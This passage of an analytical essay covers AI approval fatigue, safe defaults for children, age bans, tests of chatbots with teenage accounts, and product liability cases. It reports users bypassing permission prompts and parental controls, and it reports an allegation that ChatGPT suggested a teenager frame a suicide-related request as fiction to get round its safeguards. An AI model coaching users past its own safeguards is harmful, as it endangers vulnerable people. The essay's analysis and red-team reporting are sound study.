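Users of an AI agent have to approve its actions as well as check its answers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that, by default, the agent asked for permission before every command and file change. This looks like a strong safeguard, because nothing happens without the user's consent.

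Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It described the result as *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. If 99 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of them. Anthropic had to know which commands were dangerous before it could find out whether users were paying attention.

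It therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company, telling them only that they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that Anthropic had developed to replace the prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

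There are reasons to think real users would do somewhat better than the testers. The testers were in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas a programmer might look harder at a command that could delete her company's database. The decline over a session may also be partly misleading, because people who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic also published the study to justify changing its product. But real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers for the prompts to be a dependable safeguard.

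The prompts also encouraged people to bypass them. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks. A safeguard that constantly interrupts people can therefore protect them less than one that rarely does.

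An approval prompt may also protect the company more than it protects the user. If an agent deletes something important, anyone can point out that the user clicked "approve", even if it was her sixtieth approval that afternoon. She would then be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it.

### Whom vigilance protects

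Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval before starting work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste or efficiency, so the 39% figure does not measure how well people detect danger, but it does show that they read the plans. Plans come up much less often than permission requests, and they concern what the user wants done, which she understands better than anyone else.

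Vigilance seems to work best when a person has few checks to make, has relevant knowledge that the system lacks, and can easily act on what she notices. A nurse who compares one unusual dose with the patient's chart is in this position. A recruiter who has 24 seconds for each of 300 applications has too many checks to make, and more training would not give her more time. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which is sensible as long as such reviews remain rare enough for people to take them seriously.

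Vigilance also tends to fail the people who need it most. Ho and colleagues describe a study of hospital employees who had failed at least five phishing tests in two years and had to take more intensive training, but still failed more often than their colleagues afterwards. Advising young people to tell a parent has a similar problem, since those who get into the most trouble online often already have difficulty talking to their parents. Average results can hide this, because a lesson may help confident children with attentive families but do nothing for the others.

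Schools still have good reasons to teach online safety. Children need to know how to get help, and practising over several sessions has changed behaviour in other fields. Such lessons might help the 15-year-old in the companion app example decide whether to download the app or whom to talk to, but there is much less reason to expect them to protect her three hours into a conversation at one in the morning.

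## Whether safe defaults stay on and reduce harm

A safe default protects the 15-year-old at one in the morning without her having to notice anything, but it can still fail. She or her mother may switch it off, it may not do what the company announced, or it may work as described while she comes to the same harm in another app. A company's records can show whether a setting stays on, and test accounts can show whether it works, but finding out whether harm falls requires measuring what happens to children. Companies and regulators often present one of these kinds of evidence as if it answered all three questions.

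### Why people leave settings alone

Psychologists give three main reasons why defaults persist. Changing a setting takes effort. People read the default as advice from whoever chose it. They also treat the default as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each compared people who had to opt in to something, such as organ donation or a pension plan, with people who had to opt out. The default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In yes-or-no decisions, it raised the share who ended up with the option by about 27 percentage points. If 40% of teenagers would choose a private account for themselves, a default with that effect would leave about 67% with one.

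The results varied widely, though. Of the 58, 46 showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed none and two showed the reverse. Defaults worked better when they looked like advice or the status quo. The effort needed to opt out made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments made opting out difficult. Real rules sometimes do. Chile, for example, replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement.

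*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) tested whether decision time explains some of this variation. In four experiments, defaults had a larger advantage when people had to decide quickly. When they had longer, the advantage was "trivial or nonexistent", according to the abstract. Private accounts may therefore be a weaker default for teenagers, who have months to reconsider the setting and friends who can show them how to change it.

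Studies that find no effect may also go unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and concluded that, if anything, larger effects were missing. But in 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a larger set of studies on behavioural "nudges" and found that the average effect shrank almost to zero once they adjusted for publication bias. The evidence was inconclusive for the group of nudges that includes defaults. The 27-point figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular setting, especially one that a child badly wants to change.

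### Instagram's Teen Accounts

In September 2024, Meta announced that it would move all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts, which are private, restrict messages and sensitive content, and mute notifications overnight. Meta says that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have kept these restrictions. It also says that nine in ten teenagers have kept a content setting based on film ratings for ages 13 and over (PPC Land, 2026).

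These figures are high, but the default effect explains only part of them. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the restrictions, and under-18s need it to leave the content setting, which means many teenagers cannot change these settings on their own. Some parents probably never made a choice either. When Ipsos (2025) surveyed 1,000 American parents of teenagers for Meta, 27% had not heard of Teen Accounts. The figures also exclude teenagers whom Instagram mistakes for adults.

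Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer turned whistleblower, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested whether Meta's safety tools worked. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) describes how, in March, June and July 2025, they tested 47 of the features from Meta's own list of 53 safety announcements. They set up accounts for a teenager trying to get round her restrictions, a supervising parent, and adults and teenagers trying to reach her. They judged that 30 features had disappeared or were ineffective, nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight worked as advertised.

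One failure was that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, which Teen Accounts were supposed to prevent, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. Tech360.tv's *Instagram Teen Safety Features Found Flawed, Report Says* reports that Meta called the findings erroneous and misleading.

The total of 30 includes features that Meta had discontinued and tools that users must operate themselves, so it is not a failure rate for defaults. Fairplay was also campaigning for a law that would regulate Instagram's design. The individual tests are more persuasive than the total. One message from an adult stranger's account that reaches a teenager's account shows that the block is unreliable, whoever sends it. It does not show how often real adults get through, and Fairplay's report says that it cannot estimate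 the harm.

Meta's evidence points the other way. Meta asked a safety company called Alice to stress-test the accounts, and *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports 68% less mature content in Instagram's default setting for teenagers than in a leading competitor's version for teenagers. Meta chose the tester, and Alice used Meta's guidelines to decide what counted as mature. Both results could still be right, because a content filter can work reasonably well while a block on messages fails.

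Other platforms have similar problems. Researchers writing for the Social Science Research Council tested 86 child-safety features on four platforms and classed 51 as broken, buried or missing. On Snapchat, adult accounts could find and message teenagers without restriction. A feature counted as "buried" if a child could not realistically find it in the settings. A working default avoids this problem because it is already on.

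### What Britain's code and filters achieved

Britain's age-appropriate design code probably changed many products. Steve Wood, a former deputy commissioner at the ICO, counted 128 changes to children's safety and privacy that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and 2024. The number peaked at 42 in 2021, when companies had to start following the code. Wood had helped to oversee the code, and other laws were on the way, so the code may not have caused all of these changes. A count of announcements can also overstate how many protections children have, because some of the features on Meta's list no longer existed when Béjar tested them.

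Neither Wood's count nor the ICO's own evaluation in 2023 measured whether children slept better, received fewer messages from strangers or felt less distressed.

Filters on home broadband have a longer record. In 2013, Britain's four largest internet providers agreed with the government to ask every new customer about filtering, with the filter already selected. Ofcom reported in 2014 that only 4% of new customers at Virgin Media, 5% at BT and 8% at Sky had accepted the filter, compared with 36% at TalkTalk. Virgin's installers had often skipped the question. Sky then switched the filter on for existing customers who had never made a choice, and by the end of 2015 Ofcom put take-up at Sky at 30% to 40%.

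Most British households have no children, so that was a large increase. It also fits the finding about decision time, because a screen that makes people stop and choose weakens the default. Byron had preferred such screens, but many customers who saw one declined the filter.

It is much less clear whether the filters protected anyone. In a 2017 study of 1,030 British 12- to 15-year-olds, Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash of the Oxford Internet Institute found no convincing evidence that those with filters at home had fewer upsetting experiences online. In 2018, they estimated from data on more than 18,000 young people across Europe that 17 to 77 households would have to use a filter to keep one young person from seeing sexual material. A second sample, of about 1,000 British adolescents, showed no clear benefit.

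These comparisons could hide some benefit, because parents may install a filter after their child has got into trouble. A home filter also does nothing when a child uses mobile data or a friend's connection. Przybylski and Nash did not separate families who chose a filter from those whose provider had switched it on, so their results don't measure the effect of default filtering alone.

### Lessons from Australia's ban

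Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts is a ban rather than a default, but like most defaults for children, it works only if platforms can tell which users are children.

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025 and blocked more than 300,000 others by the following March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026). These figures may overstate the effect on children, because one child may have several accounts, some of them unused.

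eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) gives a better picture. It compares answers from the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the law took effect and about three months afterwards:

| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
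| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Had used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Most children who kept their accounts did so easily. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% had passed an age check they should have failed. Only 11% had help from a parent, and 7% used a VPN.

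Some platforms made their own checks easy to beat. eSafety found that at least one had invited users who had already said they were under 16 to take an age check, in case they had entered the wrong age. Others allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five. Suppose a face scan wrongly passes a particular 15-year-old one time in five. If each attempt were independent, she would have a 67% chance of passing within five tries and an 89% chance within ten. Real attempts use the same face, so her chances would rise more slowly, but more attempts would still help her pass.

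The increases in messaging and gaming may mean that some children moved to other services. Use of Pinterest, which the law did not cover, rose from 17% to 22%. Use of AI chatbots did not change significantly. However, the survey had no comparison group. Its first round ran into the summer holidays and its second took place in term time, so the season may explain some of the changes.

The ban may have reassured parents more than it changed children's behavior. In a separate eSafety survey of 898 parents, the share who said their child had an account fell from 50% to 31%, nearly twice the fall that children reported. The two surveys covered different families and slightly different ages, but the table also shows that more parents were unaware of their children's use after the ban than before.

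Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be alike in most ways except that the ban applies only to the younger one, so if the ban works, social media use should jump at the sixteenth birthday. The researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the law took effect and three months after, and found no reliable sign of a jump in either daily use or time spent.

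The ban may still have had a useful effect that the study was too small to confirm. Barnes and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a very large gap in daily use, 45 percentage points. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. The University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) also reports that 15% to 19% of adolescents said they used a fake account and 9% to 29% said they used someone else's.

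Friends also affect whether teenagers comply with the ban. Becker Friedman Institute's *Why Bans Fail* (2026) reports that about 27% of the surveyed 14- and 15-year-olds covered by the ban complied, and that most believed their peers were still using the platforms. Because leaving alone means losing touch with friends, a teenager loses much less if they leave too. When members of the same team surveyed 792 teenagers in June, the ban was still not having an impact, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media*.

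As for harm, eSafety found no significant change in children's sleep, self-esteem, distress or wellbeing. Complaints about cyberbullying or image-based abuse involving under-16s' accounts also showed no notable change in January and February 2026 from a year earlier. But most children were still using the platforms, so these results are weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped. An editorial summarised by BMJ Group likewise distinguishes between whether a policy works and how well it has been carried out.

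Better enforcement might still produce only small gains in mental health. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews have found only small links between adolescents' social media use and their mental health. But a small average link can hide severe harm to a few children, and preventing grooming is worthwhile even if it barely changes a country's average anxiety score.

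Australia's government has moved towards enforcing its under-16 social media ban. In October 2026, the communications minister announced legal action over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, as The News International reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants* (2026). The following month, the country's highest court was hearing challenges to the law (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

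Children who had passed as 16 or older, and whom no platform had asked about their age, escaped the ban. They would also have missed a default setting that protects younger users. But a safe default gives children less reason to lie about their age than a ban does, because a child who tells the truth gets a private account instead of losing the account.

### Tests of chatbots for teenagers

Most public tests of chatbots' protections for teenagers date from 2025, and companies have since replaced the models or changed the products. The testers were usually adults posing as teenagers.

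Common Sense Media tested Meta AI, the assistant in Instagram and WhatsApp, through teenage accounts. It reported in August 2025 that the assistant responded appropriately in only about one in five conversations about dangers such as self-harm. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. In September, Common Sense Media rated Google's under-13 and teenage versions of Gemini "high risk". It concluded that both were essentially the adult product with extra filters and could still give unsafe advice about drugs, sex and mental health.

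That November, Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab published tests of ChatGPT (running GPT-5), Claude, Gemini (version 2.5) and Meta AI, using teen accounts and parental controls where these existed. The chatbots generally handled a single, explicit message about suicide well. They did much worse in long conversations where signs of illness emerged gradually, which are closer to the 15-year-old's three hours with her companion.

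Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the Character.AI app in 2025 using accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about one every four and a half minutes. The testers decided what to say and what counted as harmful, so an ordinary child might encounter far fewer. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, so the result mostly describes how the app used to work.

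Some headline figures did not come from teenage accounts. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT in 2025, but its best-known result came from repeatedly sending 60 prompts to GPT-4o through OpenAI's interface for software developers. It judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. This test ran without the protections of a teenage account, so it cannot show whether those protections work.

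OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In October 2025, it reported that an updated GPT-5 met the company's own standard in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI graded the answers with software. The test was not specific to teenagers, but it suggests that a developer can improve crisis responses within months.

Parental controls were easier to escape. Soon after OpenAI launched them in September 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he discussed suicide on the supervised account, the alert took about a day to reach the parent. That is too long for a teenager in immediate danger, though one journalist's test doesn't show how quickly alerts usually arrive.

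Age prediction could close the route that Fowler used, if it recognises that a new account belongs to a teenager. OpenAI began using it widely in ChatGPT in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. That figure came from inside the company during development, so the current error rate may be lower. Any minors the system mistakes for adults would get the adult version, so improving the teenage version would not help them.

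A protective mode can also fail while it is on. In January 2026, Common Sense Media reported that xAI's chatbot, Grok, still produced sexually violent language and dangerous advice in its Kids Mode.

### A trial that would measure harm

Researchers have shown that people often keep default settings, and that some protections work as their makers say while others fail simple tests. For children's services, it is still mostly an assumption that safe defaults reduce harm. The assumption is reasonable when a default directly blocks the harm, as when preventing strangers from messaging a child stops them from grooming her through that app. It is much less certain for a time limit, because she may spend the saved hour asleep or on another app.

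A randomised trial could test whether safe defaults stay on and reduce harm. Independent researchers would recruit teenagers through schools, with their own and their parents' consent, in places where the law does not yet require a time limit. In half of the schools, chosen at random, participants' chatbot accounts would start with a one-hour session limit and with notifications and memory off. Accounts in the other schools would keep the existing settings. All participants would keep the crisis referrals and self-harm safeguards, since it would be wrong to withhold them. Assigning the same settings to everyone in a school would reduce the chance that friends with different settings influenced one another.

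The researchers could use the company's records to see who changed the settings, and run regular checks with test accounts to see whether the settings worked. To measure harm, they would need sleep data, standard questionnaires on distress, reports of unwanted sexual contact and, with permission, hospital records of self-harm. They would also track the use of other apps. eSafety's evaluation already includes smartphone tracking and administrative records, and *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for four waves of measurement after the Australian law. Repeated measurements over a full year would help separate a lasting change from the effect of school holidays.

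The researchers should compare all the teenagers who started with the protective settings with all those in the other group, even if they later changed the settings. Teenagers who keep a protection on may already be more cautious, so comparing those who kept it with those who did not would make the setting look more effective than it is.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose 5% of teenagers suffer a particular harm each year and the defaults reduce this to 4%. The researchers would need about 6,700 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more than that because they would be assigning whole schools to each group. If the defaults reduced a rarer harm from 0.5% to 0.4%, they would need about 70,000 in each group. Few research teams could recruit that many without help from a company with millions of teenage users, or from a regulator that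 could make such a company cooperate.

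## How liability is divided when several parties could have prevented the harm

When someone is harmed, a judge or jury has to decide who pays based on whatever evidence there is, without waiting for an experiment involving tens of thousands of teenagers. The decision gives other companies some idea of what a similar harm would cost them, which affects which precautions are worth taking. Economists therefore treat liability as a way to prevent harm as well as to compensate people for it.

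### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, known as the *cheapest cost avoider*, pay for it. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the damages it avoids.

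Judge Learned Hand proposed a related test in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A tug's crew had set a barge adrift in New York harbour, and it sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that a party is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. This is now the best-known formula for a defendant's negligence, but Hand applied it to the barge's owner, who was the victim and had to bear part of the loss.

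In an invented example, ten million people use a chatbot, and 100 of them a year suffer a serious harm. Each harm costs $500,000, or $50 million in total. Either of two measures would help:

| Measure | Cost per year | Harm prevented per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every user checks answers for five minutes a week | $433 million | $40 million (80 harms) | Loss of $393 million |
| The developer changes a default setting | $15 million | $25 million (50 harms) | Gain of $10 million |

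Checking takes about 43 million hours a year, valued here at $10 an hour. Each user would give up $43 worth of time to avoid an expected loss of $4. Herley makes a similar argument about phishing. Checking would be worthwhile only if it took each user less than 28 seconds a week. The developer is therefore the cheapest cost avoider, even though its default prevents fewer harms than checking does, and it would be negligent under Hand's test if it didn't make the change.

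The $15 million should include the value of the convenience users lose because of the default, which won't appear in the developer's accounts. That total should be compared with the $25 million the default saves. Comparing it with the full $50 million would make even a $40 million default look reasonable.

The developer's choice depends on how much of the harm it expects to pay for. If only one victim in five sues and wins, changing the default saves the developer $5 million in damages but costs $15 million, so it does better by leaving the setting alone. Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages by five, but they rarely calculate awards that way.

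American courts and lawmakers have often assumed that online platforms would prevent harm without liability, because customers would leave an unsafe service. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) argue that this assumption was bad economics. Platforms can earn money from engagement that harms people, and have no financial reason to protect victims who are not their customers. The wrongdoers who use a platform are often too poor to pay damages, while the platform can use automated monitoring to stop some of them. Spier and Van Loo also doubt that liability always discourages innovation, citing a study of medical devices in which high liability, on average, created more demand for new technology than it suppressed. Their article is about platforms that host other people's wrongdoing, but the point about victims who are not customers applies at least as well to AI.

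### When someone else can prevent it more cheaply

The answer changes if 90 of the 100 harms in the invented example happen in one companion app built on the developer's model. The app's maker, the deployer, is then the cheapest cost avoider. It could introduce the same default in its app for $1 million and prevent 45 harms, worth $22.5 million. The developer's version costs far more because it also gets in the way of translators and programmers. Once the app's maker has acted, the developer's default would prevent only five more harms, worth $2.5 million, and would no longer justify its cost.

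Or suppose that 100,000 home buyers each use an AI agent once to transfer the money for a house, and that all 100 harms are frauds on those transfers. If every buyer made a five-minute phone call to confirm the account number, the calls would take about $83,000 worth of time, prevent 80 of the frauds and save $40 million. The user is therefore easily the cheapest cost avoider.

That assumes every buyer makes the call. If only one in ten does, the calls prevent eight frauds and leave 92. A default that cost $15 million and stopped half of the remaining frauds would save $23 million, so it would still be worth having. So the party that could prevent a harm most cheaply is not always the one to rely on. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea to ask who is best placed to weigh the costs and act on the result.

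In this version, both sides should take care, and the law can give both a reason to. Under a negligence rule, a developer that adopts the default isn't liable for the remaining losses, so buyers bear them and have a reason to call. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so buyers have less reason to call unless the court reduces the damages of those who didn't. But strict liability gives the developer a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of, because it pays for every fraud that remains.

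These incentives work only on people who know about them. A developer's lawyers will read the judgment, but a home buyer probably doesn't know how a court would divide her loss. When the danger is physical, fear of injury also motivates people more than any rule about damages. Reducing a careless victim's compensation may be fair, but it probably does less to make users careful than full liability does to make companies careful.

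### Why a warning does not replace a safer design

A warning is usually the cheapest precaution, so companies would like it to be enough to avoid liability. The American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement*, an influential summary of US law, largely supported this position. Under its rule, sellers could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who followed the warning.

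The 1998 version rejected this. A company that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, rather than leave a significant part of the risk in place and warn about it. The drafters reasoned that warnings may not reach the people using the product, who may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow them. Research on phishing training raises the same concerns.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this rule the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and it exploded. He had ignored a label on the tyre that warned against this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. But other manufacturers already used a safer design, and the court upheld the verdict against the tyre's maker.

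The injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not protect the developer in the invented example, because the $15 million default was available and worth its cost. The notice might protect a developer that had no practical way to reduce the errors further. States differ in how closely they follow the *Restatement*, and courts are still deciding when software counts as a product.

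### Foreseeable misuse and comparative fault

A company must generally allow for *foreseeable misuse*, meaning use against the instructions that it could reasonably have expected, such as standing on a chair or lying about one's age. R Street's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* discusses *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling and a reward system that allegedly encouraged people to share high speeds. The drivers chose to speed, which was illegal, but in 2021 the Ninth Circuit let the claim over a fatal crash go ahead, without deciding that Snap was liable.

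Even when misuse was foreseeable, the user's conduct can reduce the damages through comparative fault. If a user loses $1 million and a jury puts 30% of the blame on her, she receives $700,000. If her share is 60%, she receives $400,000 in California but nothing in Texas, which bars claims by people who are more than half to blame. Juries compare a child's conduct with that of a reasonable child of the same age, so a 15-year-old who trusted a companion chatbot would normally bear a smaller share than an adult who did the same.

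R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, wants comparative fault to count heavily against users who repeatedly and deliberately defeat an AI model's safeguards, but accepts that the company should still have to show it took reasonable precautions. This position seems right for an adult who spends an evening tricking a model. It is less convincing when a safeguard fails after one false statement, since the developer should have expected that.

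### What the jury decided in K.G.M. v. Meta

The first American trial over whether social media design had harmed a particular young user ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that K.G.M., then 20, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and was on social media "all day long" as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

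The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) took the jurors through seven questions about Meta. They found that:

1. Meta was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram.
2. Its negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.
3. Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was, or was likely to be, dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way.
4. Meta knew or should have known that users would not realise the danger.
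5. Meta failed to warn of the danger adequately.
6. A reasonable company would have given a warning or instructions for safe use.
7. The failure to warn was also a substantial factor in the harm.

The jurors gave the same answers on the Los Angeles Superior Court's form for YouTube. Ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M. on every question, Good Morning America (2026) reported.

The fourth finding bears most directly on user vigilance, because a company that should know its users will not see a danger can hardly rely on them to avoid it. But the finding is about what Meta should have known, based on the evidence in one case. It does not measure how many users or parents recognise the risk.

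The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million of the total and YouTube $1.8 million. In theory, doubling compensation in this way gives a company the right incentive to prevent harm if about half of victims recover anything.

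The *Verdict Form* for damages had a line for each of the two companies and required their shares to add up to 100%. It had no line for K.G.M., her mother, TikTok or Snap. The 70/30 split therefore doesn't mean the jurors found the family blameless, since nobody asked them to assign the family a share.

Most warnings achieve little, so the finding about warnings may seem odd. Meta had argued before the trial that a warning would have made no difference, because K.G.M. never read Instagram's terms of service. Judge Carolyn Kuhl replied in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) that K.G.M. was not asking for warnings hidden in the terms; her expert wanted large, prominent ones. Her mother testified that she would never have given her a phone had she known of the dangers, which she learned about from a television programme long after her daughter began using the apps. Hindsight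 may have influenced that testimony, but a warning has its best chance of working when an adult is making a single decision, such as buying a child's first phone.

The verdict is not final. Kuhl denied a new trial on 9 June (Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta settled the second Los Angeles test case on 30 October, during jury selection. MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reported that its 18-year-old plaintiff and a 16-year-old girl would go to trial against Snap.

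### Objections to the verdict

Many critics doubt that anyone can separate a platform's design from its content. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors not to hold the companies liable for showing or recommending other people's posts. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) calls the focus on design a way to "dodge" both that law and the First Amendment. Meta argued after the trial that the evidence kept tying K.G.M.'s problems to the content she viewed, according to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*.

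Kuhl answered that a feature can itself cause harm even if it works by leading someone to more content. This is persuasive for harms such as lost sleep, since autoplay can keep a child awake until three in the morning whatever the videos are about. It is less persuasive for body dysmorphia, a distorted view of one's own appearance, which probably depends a good deal on the pictures K.G.M. saw. The jury awarded her a single sum for all her harms, so an appeal court cannot tell how much of it was for each.

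Calvert also quotes the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who says that novels and television series use cliffhangers to keep people reading and watching. In a newspaper column, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist sympathises with the jury but rejects the legal theory, adding that infinite scroll cannot be a defect because it does what its designers intended. He would prefer a statutory duty to assess and reduce foreseeable risks. But K.G.M.'s claims at trial were for negligence and negligent failure to warn, and jurors had to answer on the form whether Meta had been negligent, which is quite close to the duty he recommends. His better argument is that a legislature can set such a duty in advance, while a company learns what a jury expects only after someone has been hurt.

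The other main objection concerns causation. Meta pointed to K.G.M.'s turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos. K.G.M. had to show only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm, which allows for other causes, but jurors get little guidance on how large a factor must be. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict in the Los Angeles Social Media Addiction Bellwether Trial*, warns that an appeal court could reduce or cancel the award.

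*Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate* (Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff, 2025) proposes a narrower basis for liability that might avoid some of these problems. A company would be liable for harm to a minor if it had not taken reasonable steps to apply the right rules for the child's age. Those rules could be a ban, a protective default or a requirement for parental consent. A jury would then decide whether the company had switched on the protections for a 15-year-old, which is easier than deciding whether an app is addictive. The proposal still depends on age checks, which make errors.

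### Chatbots in court

A chatbot company has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than Instagram does, because its own model writes the responses. But R Street warns that nearly everything a model produces results from some design decision, so a broad reading of K.G.M. could make companies liable for lawful speech and lead them to restrict their models.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the app's design had drawn him into a harmful attachment to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia argue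 that Google was liable as the maker of a component, a theory that could apply to any developer whose model runs inside another company's app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

*Raine v. OpenAI* tests the misuse defence more directly. Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged their 16-year-old son from confiding in them and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied causing his death and argued in its November 2025 answer that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms of use barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent, barred anyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and told users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100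 times.

These terms could matter in several ways, and none of them is an obvious winner:

- **As a contract.** OpenAI's terms limit its liability, but California courts do not enforce such limits for fraud or gross negligence, and minors can usually cancel their contracts.
- **As evidence of misuse.** California's standard jury instructions treat misuse as a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to respond to talk of suicide, which suggests that it did foresee such talk.
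- **As a reason to reduce damages.** A jury could assign Adam some of the fault for evading safeguards. His parents allege that ChatGPT itself suggested he could get the information by saying it was for a story. If that is true, it would be much harder to blame him.

No court has yet ruled on OpenAI's defence in a way that other courts could follow. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously, but they can still raise defences based on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault.

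Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The states say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted with violence or suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. Florida had made similar claims in June, so nine state courts may consider much the same questions and reach different answers. No court has yet found these allegations to be true.

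A state that sues over false advertising may not have to prove what caused one person's illness, which is the hardest part of a case like K.G.M.'s. The sums can also be much larger. The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case that state prosecutors had brought, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026). But money from such cases usually goes to the state, and a company could respond by weakening its promises instead of making its product safer.

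### Victims who never used the chatbot

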